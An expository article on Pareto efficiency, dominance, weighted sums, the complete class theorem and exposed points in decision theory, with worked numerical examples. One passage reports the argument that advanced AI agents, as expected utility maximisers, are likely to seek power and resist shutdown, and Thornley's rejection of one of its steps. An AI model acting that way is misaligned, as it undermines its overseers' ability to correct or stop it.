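# Optimality notions for agents: Pareto efficiency and exposed points in decision theory

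## What does it mean for an agent to leave value unclaimed?

In decision theory and economics, an option is Pareto efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no available alternative is better in some respect and no worse in any other. The idea is named after Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who used it to compare states of a whole society. Decision theorists apply it to a single agent, meaning anything that chooses among options, such as a person or a computer program. An agent that picks an inefficient option leaves value unclaimed because it could have had more of something it cares about without giving up anything else.

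Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent must avoid leaving value unclaimed, and about what else is true of an agent that does avoid it. Many have argued over the years that an agent that wastes nothing must act as if it assigned a number to every outcome and pursued the highest average. Others reply that wasting nothing requires far less. The dispute is partly about rationality and partly about geometry, because only some efficient options, called exposed points, can be the sole winner under a weighted sum of the agent's criteria.

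### Options as lists of numbers

A payoff vector represents an option as a list of numbers, with one number, or coordinate, for each criterion. An agent's feasible set contains all the payoff vectors it can bring about. The definition does not specify what the coordinates stand for, and different literatures use them for different things.

Economists usually measure value separately for each person. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) take a society of *n* people and describe each outcome by *n* utilities, one per person. A utility is a number that is higher the better the outcome is for that person. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe outcomes the same way, with one utility per principal, for a single agent that decides on behalf of several principals who want different things.

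Statisticians apply Pareto optimality to possible worlds instead of people. The agent knows how each action would turn out in each world, but not which world is actual. Statisticians call a decision rule admissible if it is Pareto optimal across worlds. In the essay *Complete Class*, Demski (2018) points out that the proof of the central theorem about admissible rules still works if the worlds are replaced with people, and it then becomes an argument about how a group should decide. Demski also warns against making too much of this, since a shared derivation does not make a person's uncertainty the same thing as a society's conflicts of interest.

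The coordinates can also be quantities of goods. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three fewer apples and the same number of oranges as she would have had without trading. If she values apples at all, the trades were a mistake regardless of how much she values oranges relative to apples.

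Finally, the coordinates can represent one agent's separate goals. Nisan (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, imagines someone who cares about their own welfare, their family's, the survival of civilisation and the total welfare of all mammals, but has never decided how much of one to give up for another. Each entry is how much of one goal the person can expect from a given way of living.

### Dominance, and a weaker cousin of efficiency

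One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In symbols, a vector *v* dominates *u* when *v*ᵢ ≥ *u*ᵢ for every coordinate *i* and *v*ᵢ > *u*ᵢ for some *i*. An option is Pareto optimal when no feasible option dominates it.

A weaker condition, *weak* Pareto optimality, requires only that no feasible option be strictly better on every criterion. Suppose an agent can have (10, 0) or (10, 2). The option (10, 0) is not Pareto optimal, because (10, 2) dominates it. It is still weakly Pareto optimal, because neither option is strictly better in the first coordinate. An agent that settles for (10, 0) therefore satisfies the weak condition even though it gives up two units and gains nothing in return. For this reason, Che and colleagues regard weak Pareto optimality as the less satisfactory standard for judging choices, although it is often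 easier to prove theorems about. "Efficient", without qualification, means the strong condition.

### Four options in two worlds

Suppose an agent must choose one of four options before it learns which of two worlds it is in. It has no more reason to expect one world than the other.

| Option | Payoff in world 1 | Payoff in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 3 |

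C dominates E because it yields one unit more in either world. An agent that chooses E therefore leaves value unclaimed in the simplest sense, whatever it believes about which world is likelier. No other pair of options in the table shows dominance. A does better than C in world 1 and worse in world 2, and B does the reverse. So A, B and C are all efficient, as long as the agent has only these four options.

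Suppose the agent can flip a fair coin whose outcome is independent of which world is actual, taking A on heads and B on tails. This is a mixture, a random choice among options, and its expected payoffs are the average of A's and B's, which is 5 in each world. The vector (5, 5) dominates C. The coin need not be fair. If the agent takes A with probability *p* and B otherwise, its expected payoffs are 10*p* in world 1 and 10(1 − *p*) in world 2, so any *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a mixture that dominates C. Demski makes the same point with a cautious action worth (2, 2) and two bolder ones worth (1, 10) and (10, 1), where the cautious action is dominated only if the agent can randomise.

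The coin pays the agent 10 or 0, never the average of 5, so half the time the agent gets nothing where C would have paid 4. To say that the mixture is better than C in each world, we have to measure payoffs on a scale where a gamble is worth its average payoff, so that an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth more than a sure 4. Money is not such a scale for most people. Demski gets the scale by applying a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern separately inside each world. By that theorem, an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms can be described by utilities that average in this way. Demski finds this "a little unsatisfying", because it assumes the axioms in the middle of an argument meant to support a theory of rational choice, and sketches a way to use weaker ones. The worry is fair, because the claim that an agent wastes value by choosing C rests partly on an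 assumption about how the agent ought to feel about gambles.

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its points. The four options alone are isolated points, but with all their mixtures included they form a triangle with corners at A, B and E, and C inside it. The efficient options are then exactly the points on the edge from A to B.

Whether convexity is a reasonable assumption depends on the case. Che and colleagues call it a mild one for a society, and it holds if, for instance, every lottery over social outcomes is feasible. Nisan gets convexity with little further assumption by treating the agent's options as policies, which are complete plans that fix what it will do after each possible observation. For any two policies, there is a third in which the agent tosses a coin today and follows whichever of the two comes up. This requires an agent that can commit to a plan, and Nisan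 sets aside the difficulty of computing one.

### Weights and expected utility

Dominance leaves A and B unranked. The usual way to rank them is by weights, nonnegative numbers, not all zero, that turn a payoff vector into a single score:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

When the coordinates are people, the weights set how much each person counts. When the coordinates are worlds and the weights add up to one, the weights can be read as probabilities. The score is then the option's expected utility, which is its utility in each world times that world's probability, summed over all worlds. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks an option with the highest expected utility.

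If both worlds have probability one half, A and B score 5 each, C scores 4 and E scores 3. If world 1 has probability 0.7, A scores 7, B drops to 3 and C stays at 4. The ranking of A and B depends on the probabilities, but C scores higher than E whatever they are. This makes dominance an attractive starting point, because a critic who objects only to dominated choices doesn't need to know the agent's probabilities or dispute its values.

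### Best options and maximal ones

An efficient agent need not choose the best option available. Sen's (1997) *Maximization and the Act of Choice* builds its account of choice on maximising, which demands less. An option is *best* if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and *maximal* if no other option is better than it. A best option is always maximal. A maximal option is also best when the agent can compare every pair of options, because "not worse than" then amounts to "at least as good as". If the agent cannot compare some pairs, a maximal option may not be best.

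For example, if an agent ranks the options in the table only by dominance, A, B and C are all maximal. None of them is best, because none is at least as good as the other two. If mixtures are allowed, C is no longer maximal and every point between A and B becomes maximal, but there is still no best option.

Ordinary life may contain plenty of such cases. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) opens with Patricia, who is choosing between a career as an artist and one as a banker. Neither life seems better for her overall. They don't seem exactly equal either, because then a slight improvement to one, such as an extra $1,000, should make it the better choice, and it doesn't seem to. If these appearances are right, both careers are maximal and neither is best, though the paper goes on to argue against the idea that such gaps in the ranking are real.

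Patricia must still do something. People may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging, which Sen calls "decisional inescapability." *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes how they might do so in two stages. A person first finds the maximal options, then picks among them by some secondary criterion, often with some randomness. An agent leaves value unclaimed when it takes an option that is not maximal, so if Patricia ends up in banking this way, she has left none unclaimed.

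### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument about efficient agents turns on the relations among three claims that one might make about an agent:

- It never chooses a dominated option.
- Nobody can drain it of resources.
- It maximises one utility function.

The claim about draining concerns what other people can do to the agent. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion and back to mushroom, ending up with the same slice and one penny less. A series of trades like this is called a money pump.

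An agent can choose a dominated option without being pumped, although the two failings coincide in the pizza case and authors often treat them as one. Suppose an agent holds option E and turns down every offer. Nobody can extract money from it, but it will also turn down a free swap from E to C, which would give it one more unit of payoff in whichever world it is in.

The claim about a utility function is broader than the other two. Many utility functions are compatible with a single choice of A from the table, but saying that the agent maximises one means that the same assignment of numbers accounts for everything it would choose, whatever the menu. The claim is only about the agent's behaviour, so the agent need not have any such numbers in mind.

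People have wanted to derive this last claim from the other two because the other two are hard to object to. Hardly anyone will defend paying to go round in a circle, although *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) describes a traveller who moves between cities and simply enjoys the trip. A utility function, by contrast, is a strong and useful thing to know about an agent. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, his spending will look as if he had put a consistent price on a life, say $500,000, even if he finds the idea offensive. This sets aside options too large for his remaining budget. If no price fits his decisions, he could have saved more people with the same money. The modest premise that he wastes nothing therefore implies a price that can be used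 to predict what he will fund next.

Nisan finds arguments from waste attractive because they give people a reason to change. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents who already satisfy its axioms. An argument from waste can apply to a person with muddled goals, because it identifies a policy that would give them more of what they want.

Writers on AI safety have a further motive. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure in an artificial agent. Expected utility theory offers the utility function as a candidate for the first and probabilities for the second. Some writers also draw predictions from the theory, and Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the usual reasoning: sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies, an agent that avoids dominated strategies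 must be representable as an expected utility maximiser, and such maximisers are likely to seek power and resist being shut down. Thornley rejects the second step. Authors commonly credit it to "coherence theorems", but on Thornley's reading none of the theorems they cite establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The theorem about admissible rules that Demski discusses does, but it assumes that the agent can rank all its actions within each world.

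## Why does efficiency across possible worlds look like maximising a weighted sum?

Suppose an agent can rank its options within each possible world and can also mix them. If it picks a Pareto optimal option, then some set of weights on the possible worlds gives that option the highest weighted score available. These weights come from the shape of the feasible set, and the agent need not have used or known them.

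### The separating hyperplane

Let *F* be a convex feasible set and *u* a Pareto optimal point in it. Write *w*·*y* for the weighted sum *w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ. The claim is that there are weights *w*, none negative and not all zero, such that *w*·*y* ≤ *w*·*u* for every *y* in *F*.

Let *P* be the set of all points that are strictly better than *u* on every coordinate, whether or not the agent can reach them. With two worlds, *P* is everything above and to the right of *u*. No point of *P* is feasible, because a feasible one would dominate *u*, so *P* and *F* do not overlap. Both sets are convex.

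The separating hyperplane theorem applies to any two convex sets that do not overlap. In the plane, it guarantees a straight line with one set on each side, although the sets may touch the line. With three coordinates the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. In symbols, there is a list of numbers *w*, not all zero, and a number *d* such that

*w*·*x* ≥ *d* for every *x* in *P*, and *w*·*y* ≤ *d* for every *y* in *F*.

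The list *w* is the hyperplane's normal vector, which is perpendicular to it. No entry of *w* can be negative. Suppose *w*₁ were negative. *P* contains points whose first coordinate is as large as we like while the others stay fixed, so *w*·*x* would eventually drop below *d* as the first coordinate grew, which contradicts the first inequality.

We still need to show that *u* lies on the hyperplane. Since *u* is feasible, *w*·*u* ≤ *d*. But *P* contains points as close to *u* as we like, and all of them have a weighted sum of at least *d*, so *w*·*u* ≥ *d*. Hence *w*·*u* = *d*. No feasible point has a weighted sum greater than *d*, so *u* maximises it.

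Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which option has the largest weighted sum. We can therefore divide the weights by their total so that they add up to 1, and read them as probabilities.

In the earlier example, a fair coin between A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10) gives the efficient point (5, 5). The separating line is *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 10 and the weights are one half each. The option C = (4, 4) shows why the proof needs convexity. If the agent cannot mix, C is efficient, but no weights give it the highest weighted sum, because C always scores 4 and at least one of A and B scores 5 or more.

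### From weights back to efficiency

The reverse direction is easier to prove. If every weight is strictly positive, any option with the highest score is Pareto optimal. An option that dominated it would be higher on at least one coordinate and no lower on the rest, so it would have a higher score. This argument works for any feasible set, convex or not.

If some weights are zero, maximising the weighted sum guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no alternative is better in every world. Any such alternative would have a higher weighted sum, because at least one weight is positive. But if an agent puts all its weight on world 1, the earlier pair (10, 0) and (10, 2) both score 10, so the agent may pick the dominated option, (10, 0).

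The two results are not exact converses, because the hyperplane proof allows zero weights. But if the agent has finitely many basic options and all their mixtures, every efficient point maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. For an efficient point *u*, the directions from *u* towards every mixture, taken at every length, form a cone that has finitely many edges and contains its own boundary. The cone contains no pure improvement, meaning a direction that raises some coordinate without lowering another, because following one a little way from *u* would lead to a mixture that dominates *u*. We can therefore tilt the hyperplane until every pure improvement lies strictly on the far side from the cone. An improvement in world 3 alone then has a positive score. That score is *w*₃ times the size of the improvement, so *w*₃ is positive, and the same argument applies to every other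 world.

If the feasible set has a curved boundary, the cone may lack part of its own boundary. Some efficient points then maximise a weighted sum only if at least one world has zero weight. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) replaces that zero with an infinitely small positive weight.

### One choice, many weights

If C instead yields (6, 6), with A and B as before, and *p* is the weight on world 1, then A scores 10*p*, B scores 10(1 − *p*) and C scores 6 for every *p*. C scores highest when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, ties with B at 0.4 and ties with A at 0.6. Someone who sees the agent choose C can conclude only that *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6 inclusive. C is now a corner of the feasible set, so many different lines can touch it without cutting into the set.

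On a flat edge, by contrast, a single weight makes many options best. A fair coin between A and C yields (8, 3), which is a best option only if *p* is exactly 0.6. But at that weight A, C and every mixture of the two score 6, so the weight does not explain why the agent chose this mixture over any other point on the edge.

### Pearce's lemma

Game theory states the same result in terms of beliefs. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) asked what one can infer about a game's outcome from the players' rationality and information. In a two-player game, the opponent's possible strategies replace the possible worlds, and the weights become a belief about what the opponent will do.

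*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) presents Pearce's result for finite games in two parts. First, a strategy is a best response to some belief exactly when no mixture does strictly better against every opposing strategy, which corresponds to weak Pareto optimality with nonnegative weights. Second, it is a best response to a belief that gives every opposing strategy a positive probability exactly when no mixture weakly dominates it, which corresponds to Pareto optimality with strictly positive weights.

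The primer illustrates strict dominance with a player who has three strategies, T, M and B. T yields 2 if the opponent plays left and 0 if they play right. M does the reverse, and B yields 0 either way. As in the earlier table, neither T nor M dominates B alone, but choosing between them with a fair coin does, because it yields 1 on average against either move. No belief about the opponent could therefore justify B. The primer's general proof uses the hyperplane argument above, with the payoffs shifted so that *u* is at zero.

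To defend a choice, one only has to produce a single belief that would justify it. The lemma is useful because it lets one rule out a choice without checking every possible belief. A single better mixture is enough, as de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) stress in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, where they call the result the Wald-Pearce lemma.

One of their examples is a firm that can bet on either of two technologies. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can also wait and bet later, but waiting multiplies its payoff by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so it gets at most 5δ. Betting at once guarantees at least 3, so waiting makes no sense if δ is below 3/5. Choosing a technology by coin toss and betting at once guarantees an expected payoff of 4, which rules out waiting for any δ below 4/5. If δ is at least 4/5, waiting can be justified if the firm thinks the technologies are equally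 likely to succeed and expects to learn which is right before it has to bet.

*The Many Faces of Rationalizability* notes that versions of the result for any number of players allow a player to believe that the opponents' strategies are correlated. This is necessary with three or more players because the hyperplane puts a weight on each combination of opposing strategies, and these weights may not be a product of separate beliefs about each opponent.

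### Wald's complete class theorem

Statisticians had a version of this decades before Pearce. A statistician sees some data and has to act on it, for example by estimating an unknown quantity. A decision rule specifies an action for each possible set of data, so it is a policy in the sense used here. Its risk in a given state of the world is its expected loss if that state is the true one, so risk is a payoff with the sign reversed. A prior is a probability distribution over the states, chosen before seeing the data, and a Bayes rule is a decision rule that minimises expected risk under some prior.

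Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes rule, some Bayes rule has no greater risk in any state. Statisticians can therefore consider only Bayes rules without accepting more risk. A class of rules is *complete* if, for every rule outside it, it contains a rule that dominates that one. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, studied the case of finitely many possible data distributions and finitely many decisions. With finitely many states, the geometry is the same as before. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) takes the hyperplane that touches the set of achievable risks at an admissible rule and scales its normal vector so that the entries sum to 1. The result is a prior under which that rule is a Bayes rule.

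A Bayes rule can be inadmissible if its prior gives some state a probability of zero, as the choice between (10, 0) and (10, 2) showed. Some statements of the theorem omit this exception. *On Experiments* (2025), for example, states that a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior, so that choosing an admissible rule is equivalent to choosing a prior. Admissible rules and priors also don't match one to one, since C = (6, 6) is optimal for a range of priors, and a range of choices is optimal when the prior is exactly 0.6.

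*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) points out that in infinite problems the Bayes rules may not form a complete class, and some admissible rules may be only limits of Bayes rules. The paper also recalls a case in which dominance is hard to spot. Suppose someone wants to estimate several unknown means from noisy measurements and judges the estimates by their squared error. The obvious rule is to report the sample averages. With three or more means, this rule is inadmissible because the James-Stein estimator, which shrinks the averages, has a lower risk. Other rules dominate the James-Stein estimator in turn. A competent person can therefore use a dominated rule for years without noticing, even in a textbook problem.

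Demski argues in *Complete Class* that the theorem is a better foundation for expected utility than rivals such as money pump and Dutch book arguments. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss to anyone whose betting odds break the laws of probability. Both arguments use hypothetical games, usually played for money, to constrain an agent's actual decisions. Demski objects that an agent that cares about consequences has no reason to make its decisions fit a thought experiment. Belief is also not the same as willingness to bet.

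The complete class theorem, by contrast, concerns the decision the agent faces. If no prior fits the agent's policy, another available policy is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. Critics can show the agent its mistake by pointing out the better policy, without having to take its money. This seems to be an advantage, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one efficient policy to another.

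Demski also removes the usual assumption that the agent knows how probable each observation is in each state, which is a lot to assume in an argument for having probabilities at all. Demski describes the worlds in more detail, so that each one determines what the agent will observe. For example, two worlds replace the single world where the temperature is zero and the thermometer might be wrong. The temperature is zero in both, but the thermometer reads zero in the first and one in the second.

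### Responding to an observation

Efficiency applies to whole policies, and an observer who sees only part of an efficient policy can easily mistake it for waste. De Oliveira and Lamba describe a chief executive considering a project that needs two rounds of investment, each costing 1. The project returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. The executive invests in the first round and then pulls out, losing 1 whatever the conditions are. This looks like a dominated choice, because staying out would have cost nothing. But the executive may have had a sensible policy of investing in the first round and continuing only if the news was good. If the news is reliable, that policy yields 2 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, which is better than staying out as long as good conditions have a weight of more than one third.

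Wentworth, in *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*, derives what an efficient policy must look like from the inside. Let *X* be the actual world. The agent does not see *X* itself but only an observation *f*(*X*), which may be the same in many worlds. A policy *A* specifies a response *A*(*o*) to each possible observation *o*. By the hyperplane argument, an efficient policy maximises the sum over all worlds of

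*w*(*X*) × *u*(*A*(*f*(*X*)), *X*),

where *w*(*X*) is the weight on world *X* and *u* is the payoff there.

The response to an observation *o* affects only the terms of the weighted sum for worlds where the agent would observe *o*. The best response therefore maximises the weighted sum over those worlds. Dividing this sum by the total weight of those worlds does not change which response is best, and it gives the expected utility conditional on *o*.

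For example, suppose three worlds have weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a lamp shines red in the first two and green in the third. On seeing red, the agent can take an action that scores 10 in world 1 and 0 in world 2, or one that does the reverse. These add 2 and 3 to the weighted sum, so the second action is better. World 3 doesn't affect this choice, despite having the largest weight, because the lamp is green there. Someone who conditions on the red light would rescale the weights on worlds 1 and 2 to 0.4 and 0.6, get expected scores of 4 and 6, and choose the same action.

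Strictly positive weights matter here because if every world consistent with *o* has zero weight, the response to *o* doesn't affect the total score. An agent maximising that score could then do anything on seeing *o*. The conditional expectation would also require dividing by zero.

The agent in this derivation never revises a stored set of beliefs, and it need not be a single mind in one place. *Distributed Decisions* gives the example of two friends who want to watch a film. One checks whether Netflix has it while the other looks through a pile of DVDs, finds nothing, and then checks Netflix too. One person who checked Netflix twice would look forgetful, but the two friends may be doing as well as they can given how slowly they communicate. If their joint plan is optimal, each response in it must be optimal given the others, since otherwise changing that response would improve the plan.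 The converse does not hold, because changing several responses at once may improve a plan that no single change improves.

The derivation also assumes that the agent's response to one observation has no effect in worlds where the agent observes something else. This assumption can fail in cases like Newcomb's problem, where a predictor sets the payoffs by forecasting what the agent will do.

### Are the weights beliefs?

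The proof alone does not establish that efficient agents have probabilistic beliefs. It also yields weights when the coordinates are people, and nobody thinks those weights are probabilities. When the coordinates are quantities of goods, Wentworth suggests setting the weight on money to 1, so that the other weights become prices. To interpret the weights as beliefs, we need to know more about what the coordinates measure.

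The main difficulty is that the weights depend on the units of payoff. Dominance compares payoffs only within a world, so changing the unit in one world doesn't affect dominance. If we measure payoffs in world 2 in units half the size, the earlier options A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (6, 6) become (10, 0), (0, 20) and (6, 12). The agent and its situation are the same, and it still chooses C. But the weights on world 1 that make C the unique winner now run from 4/7 (about 0.57) to 0.75, instead of from 0.4 to 0.6. By choosing suitable units, we could turn any strictly positive weights into any other strictly positive weights.

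A weight therefore combines how likely the agent thinks a world is with how much one unit of payoff matters there. To separate the two, we need some reason to think that a unit is worth the same in every world. Wentworth gives one by stipulating that the coordinates measure the same goal in different worlds. Equal worth is plausible for a firm that counts its profits in dollars, if a dollar is as useful to it in a recession as in a boom. It is less plausible if we build the utilities separately within each world, as Demski does with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because that theorem leaves the unit of each scale arbitrary.

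Even with the units settled, the weights may describe an agent's choice without having produced it. A commenter on Demski's essay made this objection using Nash bargaining, a procedure for dividing gains between parties that always yields a Pareto optimal outcome. Once the outcome is known, one can find weights under which it is optimal, but the procedure did not start from them. Demski largely accepted the point and thought it applied to individual agents too.

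Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which an agent does not attach probabilities. In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) finds that someone who follows Wald's approach to decisions may have preferences that conflict with expected utility and yet always choose as if maximising it. This is true even of the minmax rule, which picks whichever option has the least bad worst case. If only A, B and their mixtures are available, an agent that follows this rule chooses the fair coin, which guarantees an expected payoff of 5. An observer would conclude that the agent thinks the two worlds equally likely, when it has no opinion. If B paid only 2 in world 2, the same rule would lead to a different mixture, and the implied weight on world 1 would drop from 1/2 to 1/6, even though a smaller prize should not change beliefs about which world is actual.

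Whether an observer can tell such an agent from an expected utility maximiser can depend on when the agent has to commit. If investors know the price when they trade, an ambiguity-averse investor, who dislikes gambles with unknown odds, may refuse either to buy or to sell an asset over a wide range of prices, which no expected utility maximiser would do. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) shows that this difference disappears if investors have to use limit orders, which fix in advance the prices at which they will buy or sell. Everything an ambiguity-averse investor does could then also be the behaviour of an expected utility maximiser.

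An efficient choice can also conflict with the agent's own beliefs. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it is in world 1 but chooses B = (0, 10). Given its beliefs, B has an expected payoff of 0.1, while A has one of 9.9. Most people would call this choice irrational, but B is efficient, and an observer could explain it by supposing that the agent is confident of world 2. The theorem guarantees only that *some* probabilities fit an efficient choice, and these need not be the probabilities that the agent actually has.

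All of this also depends on the agent's attitude to mixing. Demski proposes treating the coins as part of the world, to avoid assuming that mixed strategies come with ready-made probabilities. Even then, ruling out the version of C that pays (4, 4) requires the earlier assumption that a gamble is worth its average payoff. If we split each world in two by whether the coin lands heads or tails, taking A on heads and B on tails pays 10 and 0 in the two versions of world 1, and 0 and 10 in the two versions of world 2. C pays 4 in all four, so neither option dominates the other.

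If the payoffs are amounts of money and a cautious agent's utility is the square root of the amount, the coin is worth about 1.6 in each world and C is worth 2. C is now efficient, and it is the best option under equal weights. De Oliveira and Lamba generalise this to choices made over time. They prove that the more risk-averse an agent is, the more of its possible courses of action can be justified by some set of beliefs.

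## Which efficient choices are exposed points, and how are the others reached?

If an agent can mix its options, every efficient option maximises some weighted sum of payoffs, but it may tie with other options under all such weights. An exposed point scores higher than every other option for some choice of weights. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to describe an efficient agent by its weights, or to build one by choosing them. If nonnegative weights expose an option, an agent that maximises that weighted sum must choose it. Otherwise, any nonnegative weights that make the option optimal also make another option optimal, and sometimes that other option is dominated.

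### Faces, extreme points and exposed points

A *face* of a convex set is a convex subset that meets one condition. If it contains a mixture of two points of the set, with positive probability on each, it also contains both points. The faces of a triangle are its three corners, its three edges and the triangle itself. An extreme point is a face that consists of a single point.

An *exposed face* is the set of all points that maximise some weighted sum. If it contains only one point, that point is an exposed point. The weighted sum at a mixture is the average of its values at the points being mixed, so a mixture can maximise the sum only if all those points do. Every exposed face is therefore a face, and every exposed point is extreme.

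Geometers allow the weights in this definition to be negative. An agent that wants more on every criterion has no use for negative weights, and a point that is the unique maximiser only under such weights may be inefficient. If the weights are nonnegative, however, a unique maximiser is always Pareto optimal, even if some weights are zero. Any point that dominated the maximiser would score at least as much, so the maximiser would not be unique.

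Che and colleagues prove that if a point *u* inside a face, not on its boundary, is efficient, then so is every other point *v* of that face. Because *u* is inside the face, it is a mixture of *v* and some third point *w*. If a feasible point *v*′ dominated *v*, replacing *v* with *v*′ in the mixture would give the agent a point that dominates *u*, so *u* would not be efficient.

### Ties on a flat edge and at a smooth join

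The fair coin flip between A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10) is efficient, but under any linear scoring rule it can at most tie for best, because its score is the average of A's and B's. It is not an extreme point, so it cannot be exposed.

Some efficient extreme points, such as (1, 0) in the following example, are not the only best choice under any set of weights. Take all the points within distance 1 of (0, 0), add the point (1, −1), and include every mixture of these points. The result is a disc with one corner, at the lower right. Its boundary runs straight up from (1, −1) to (1, 0), then curves left along the circle. The efficient points are the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The table lists each set of weights once, without its multiples.

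| Point | Efficient? | Extreme? | Exposed? | Nonnegative weights it maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | yes | yes | yes | (0.6, 0.8), as the only winner |
| (0, 1) | yes | yes | yes | (0, 1), as the only winner |
| (1, 0) | yes | yes | no | (1, 0), tied |
| (1, −0.5) | no | no | no | (1, 0), tied |
| (1, −1) | no | yes | only by weights with a negative entry | (1, 0), tied |

The straight edge meets the circle at (1, 0) without a kink, so the vertical line is the only line that touches the set there. Its weights, (1, 0), give every point on the straight edge the same score of 1. The points below (1, 0) on that edge are worse in the second coordinate and no better in the first, so the only weights that support (1, 0) also support a whole segment of dominated points. The point (1, 0) also dominates the corner (1, −1), even though that corner is exposed in the geometric sense: the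 weights (1, −1) give it a score of 2, and no point of the disc scores more than about 1.41.

Suppose the coordinates are payoffs in two possible worlds. An agent at (1, 0) could move to (0.9998, 0.02), losing 0.0002 in world 1 and gaining a hundred times as much in world 2. With a smaller move, to about (0.999998, 0.002), it gains a thousand times what it loses. The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the moves get smaller, so an agent that gives world 2 any positive weight will move away from (1, 0). An agent that gives world 2 no weight has no reason to prefer (1, 0) to (1, −1). To choose (1, 0) reliably, an agent has to refuse to give up any payoff in world 1 for a gain in world 2, but still take gains in world 2 when it loses nothing in world 1.

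An example from Che and colleagues has the same structure. Two people divide one unit each of two goods. Person 1's utility is the amount of the first good that she gets. Person 2's utility is the square root of his amount of the first good plus his amount of the second. If person 1 gets all of the first good and person 2 all of the second, their utilities are (1, 1), which is efficient. But a planner who maximises the weighted sum of utilities, with weight 1 on person 1 and 0.1 on person 2, would move 0.0025 of the first good from person 1 to person 2, raising his utility by 0.05. Person 2 gets some of the first good whenever his weight is positive, however small. If his weight is zero, the weighted sum is the same whether or not he gets any of the second good.

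An unexposed extreme point can exist only if the boundary has both a curved part and a flat part. If the agent has finitely many basic options, the feasible set has only flat sides, so all its extreme points are exposed. If the boundary has no straight edges, every maximiser is unique and therefore exposed.

### Getting close with positive weights

In 1935 the Polish mathematician Stefan Straszewicz proved that the exposed points of a closed and bounded convex set are dense among its extreme points, meaning that there are exposed points as close as we like to any extreme point. One proof uses the fact that a point of the set farthest from any given centre is exposed. The sphere around that centre through the farthest point encloses the set, so the plane that touches the sphere there touches the set nowhere else. Since an extreme point is not a mixture of other points, a plane can cut off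 a small piece of the set around it. A large enough sphere can make nearly the same cut, and the point of the set farthest from that sphere's centre then lies in the small piece.

In the disc with a corner, the exposed points (0.96, 0.28), (0.9998, 0.02) and so on approach (1, 0). But Straszewicz's theorem allows negative weights, so it does not guarantee that the exposed points near an efficient point are also efficient.

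In 1953, the economist Kenneth Arrow and the statisticians Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved that every efficient point of a closed and bounded convex set is a limit of points that maximise a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. Economists care about this because the weights can serve as prices. As Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024) explain in *ABB theorems*, any optimal allocation of commodities can be approximated as closely as we like by allocations that a system of prices supports.

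In their sketch of the proof, Daniilidis and colleagues loosen the definition of dominance. With two criteria, for example, a change might count as an improvement if it gains on one criterion at least 100 times what it loses on the other. From (1, 0), an agent can make such an improvement by moving to about (0.99995, 0.01), and from there it can make no more. The hyperplane argument then gives weights under which no loosened improvement lowers the score. None of these weights can be zero, because a gain on a criterion with zero weight could not make up for even a tiny loss elsewhere. For the point (0.99995, 0.01), the weights are 1 and 0.01. As the required ratio rises from 100 to 1,000 and beyond, loosened dominance approaches ordinary dominance. Since nothing dominates (1, 0) in the ordinary sense, the points found for each ratio converge to it.

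With two criteria, the converse also holds, so the efficient points are exactly the limits of points that maximize a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. Suppose a sequence of such points has the limit *u*, and its weights, scaled to add up to 1, also converge. If both limiting weights are positive, *u* is efficient because any point that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. Otherwise, say the weights tend to (1, 0). Then *u* has the highest possible first coordinate, so any *v* that dominated *u* would have the same first coordinate and a higher second one. Every point in the sequence is efficient, so *v* does not dominate any of them, and each must have a second coordinate at least as high as *v*'s. The sequence therefore cannot converge to *u*, which is a contradiction.

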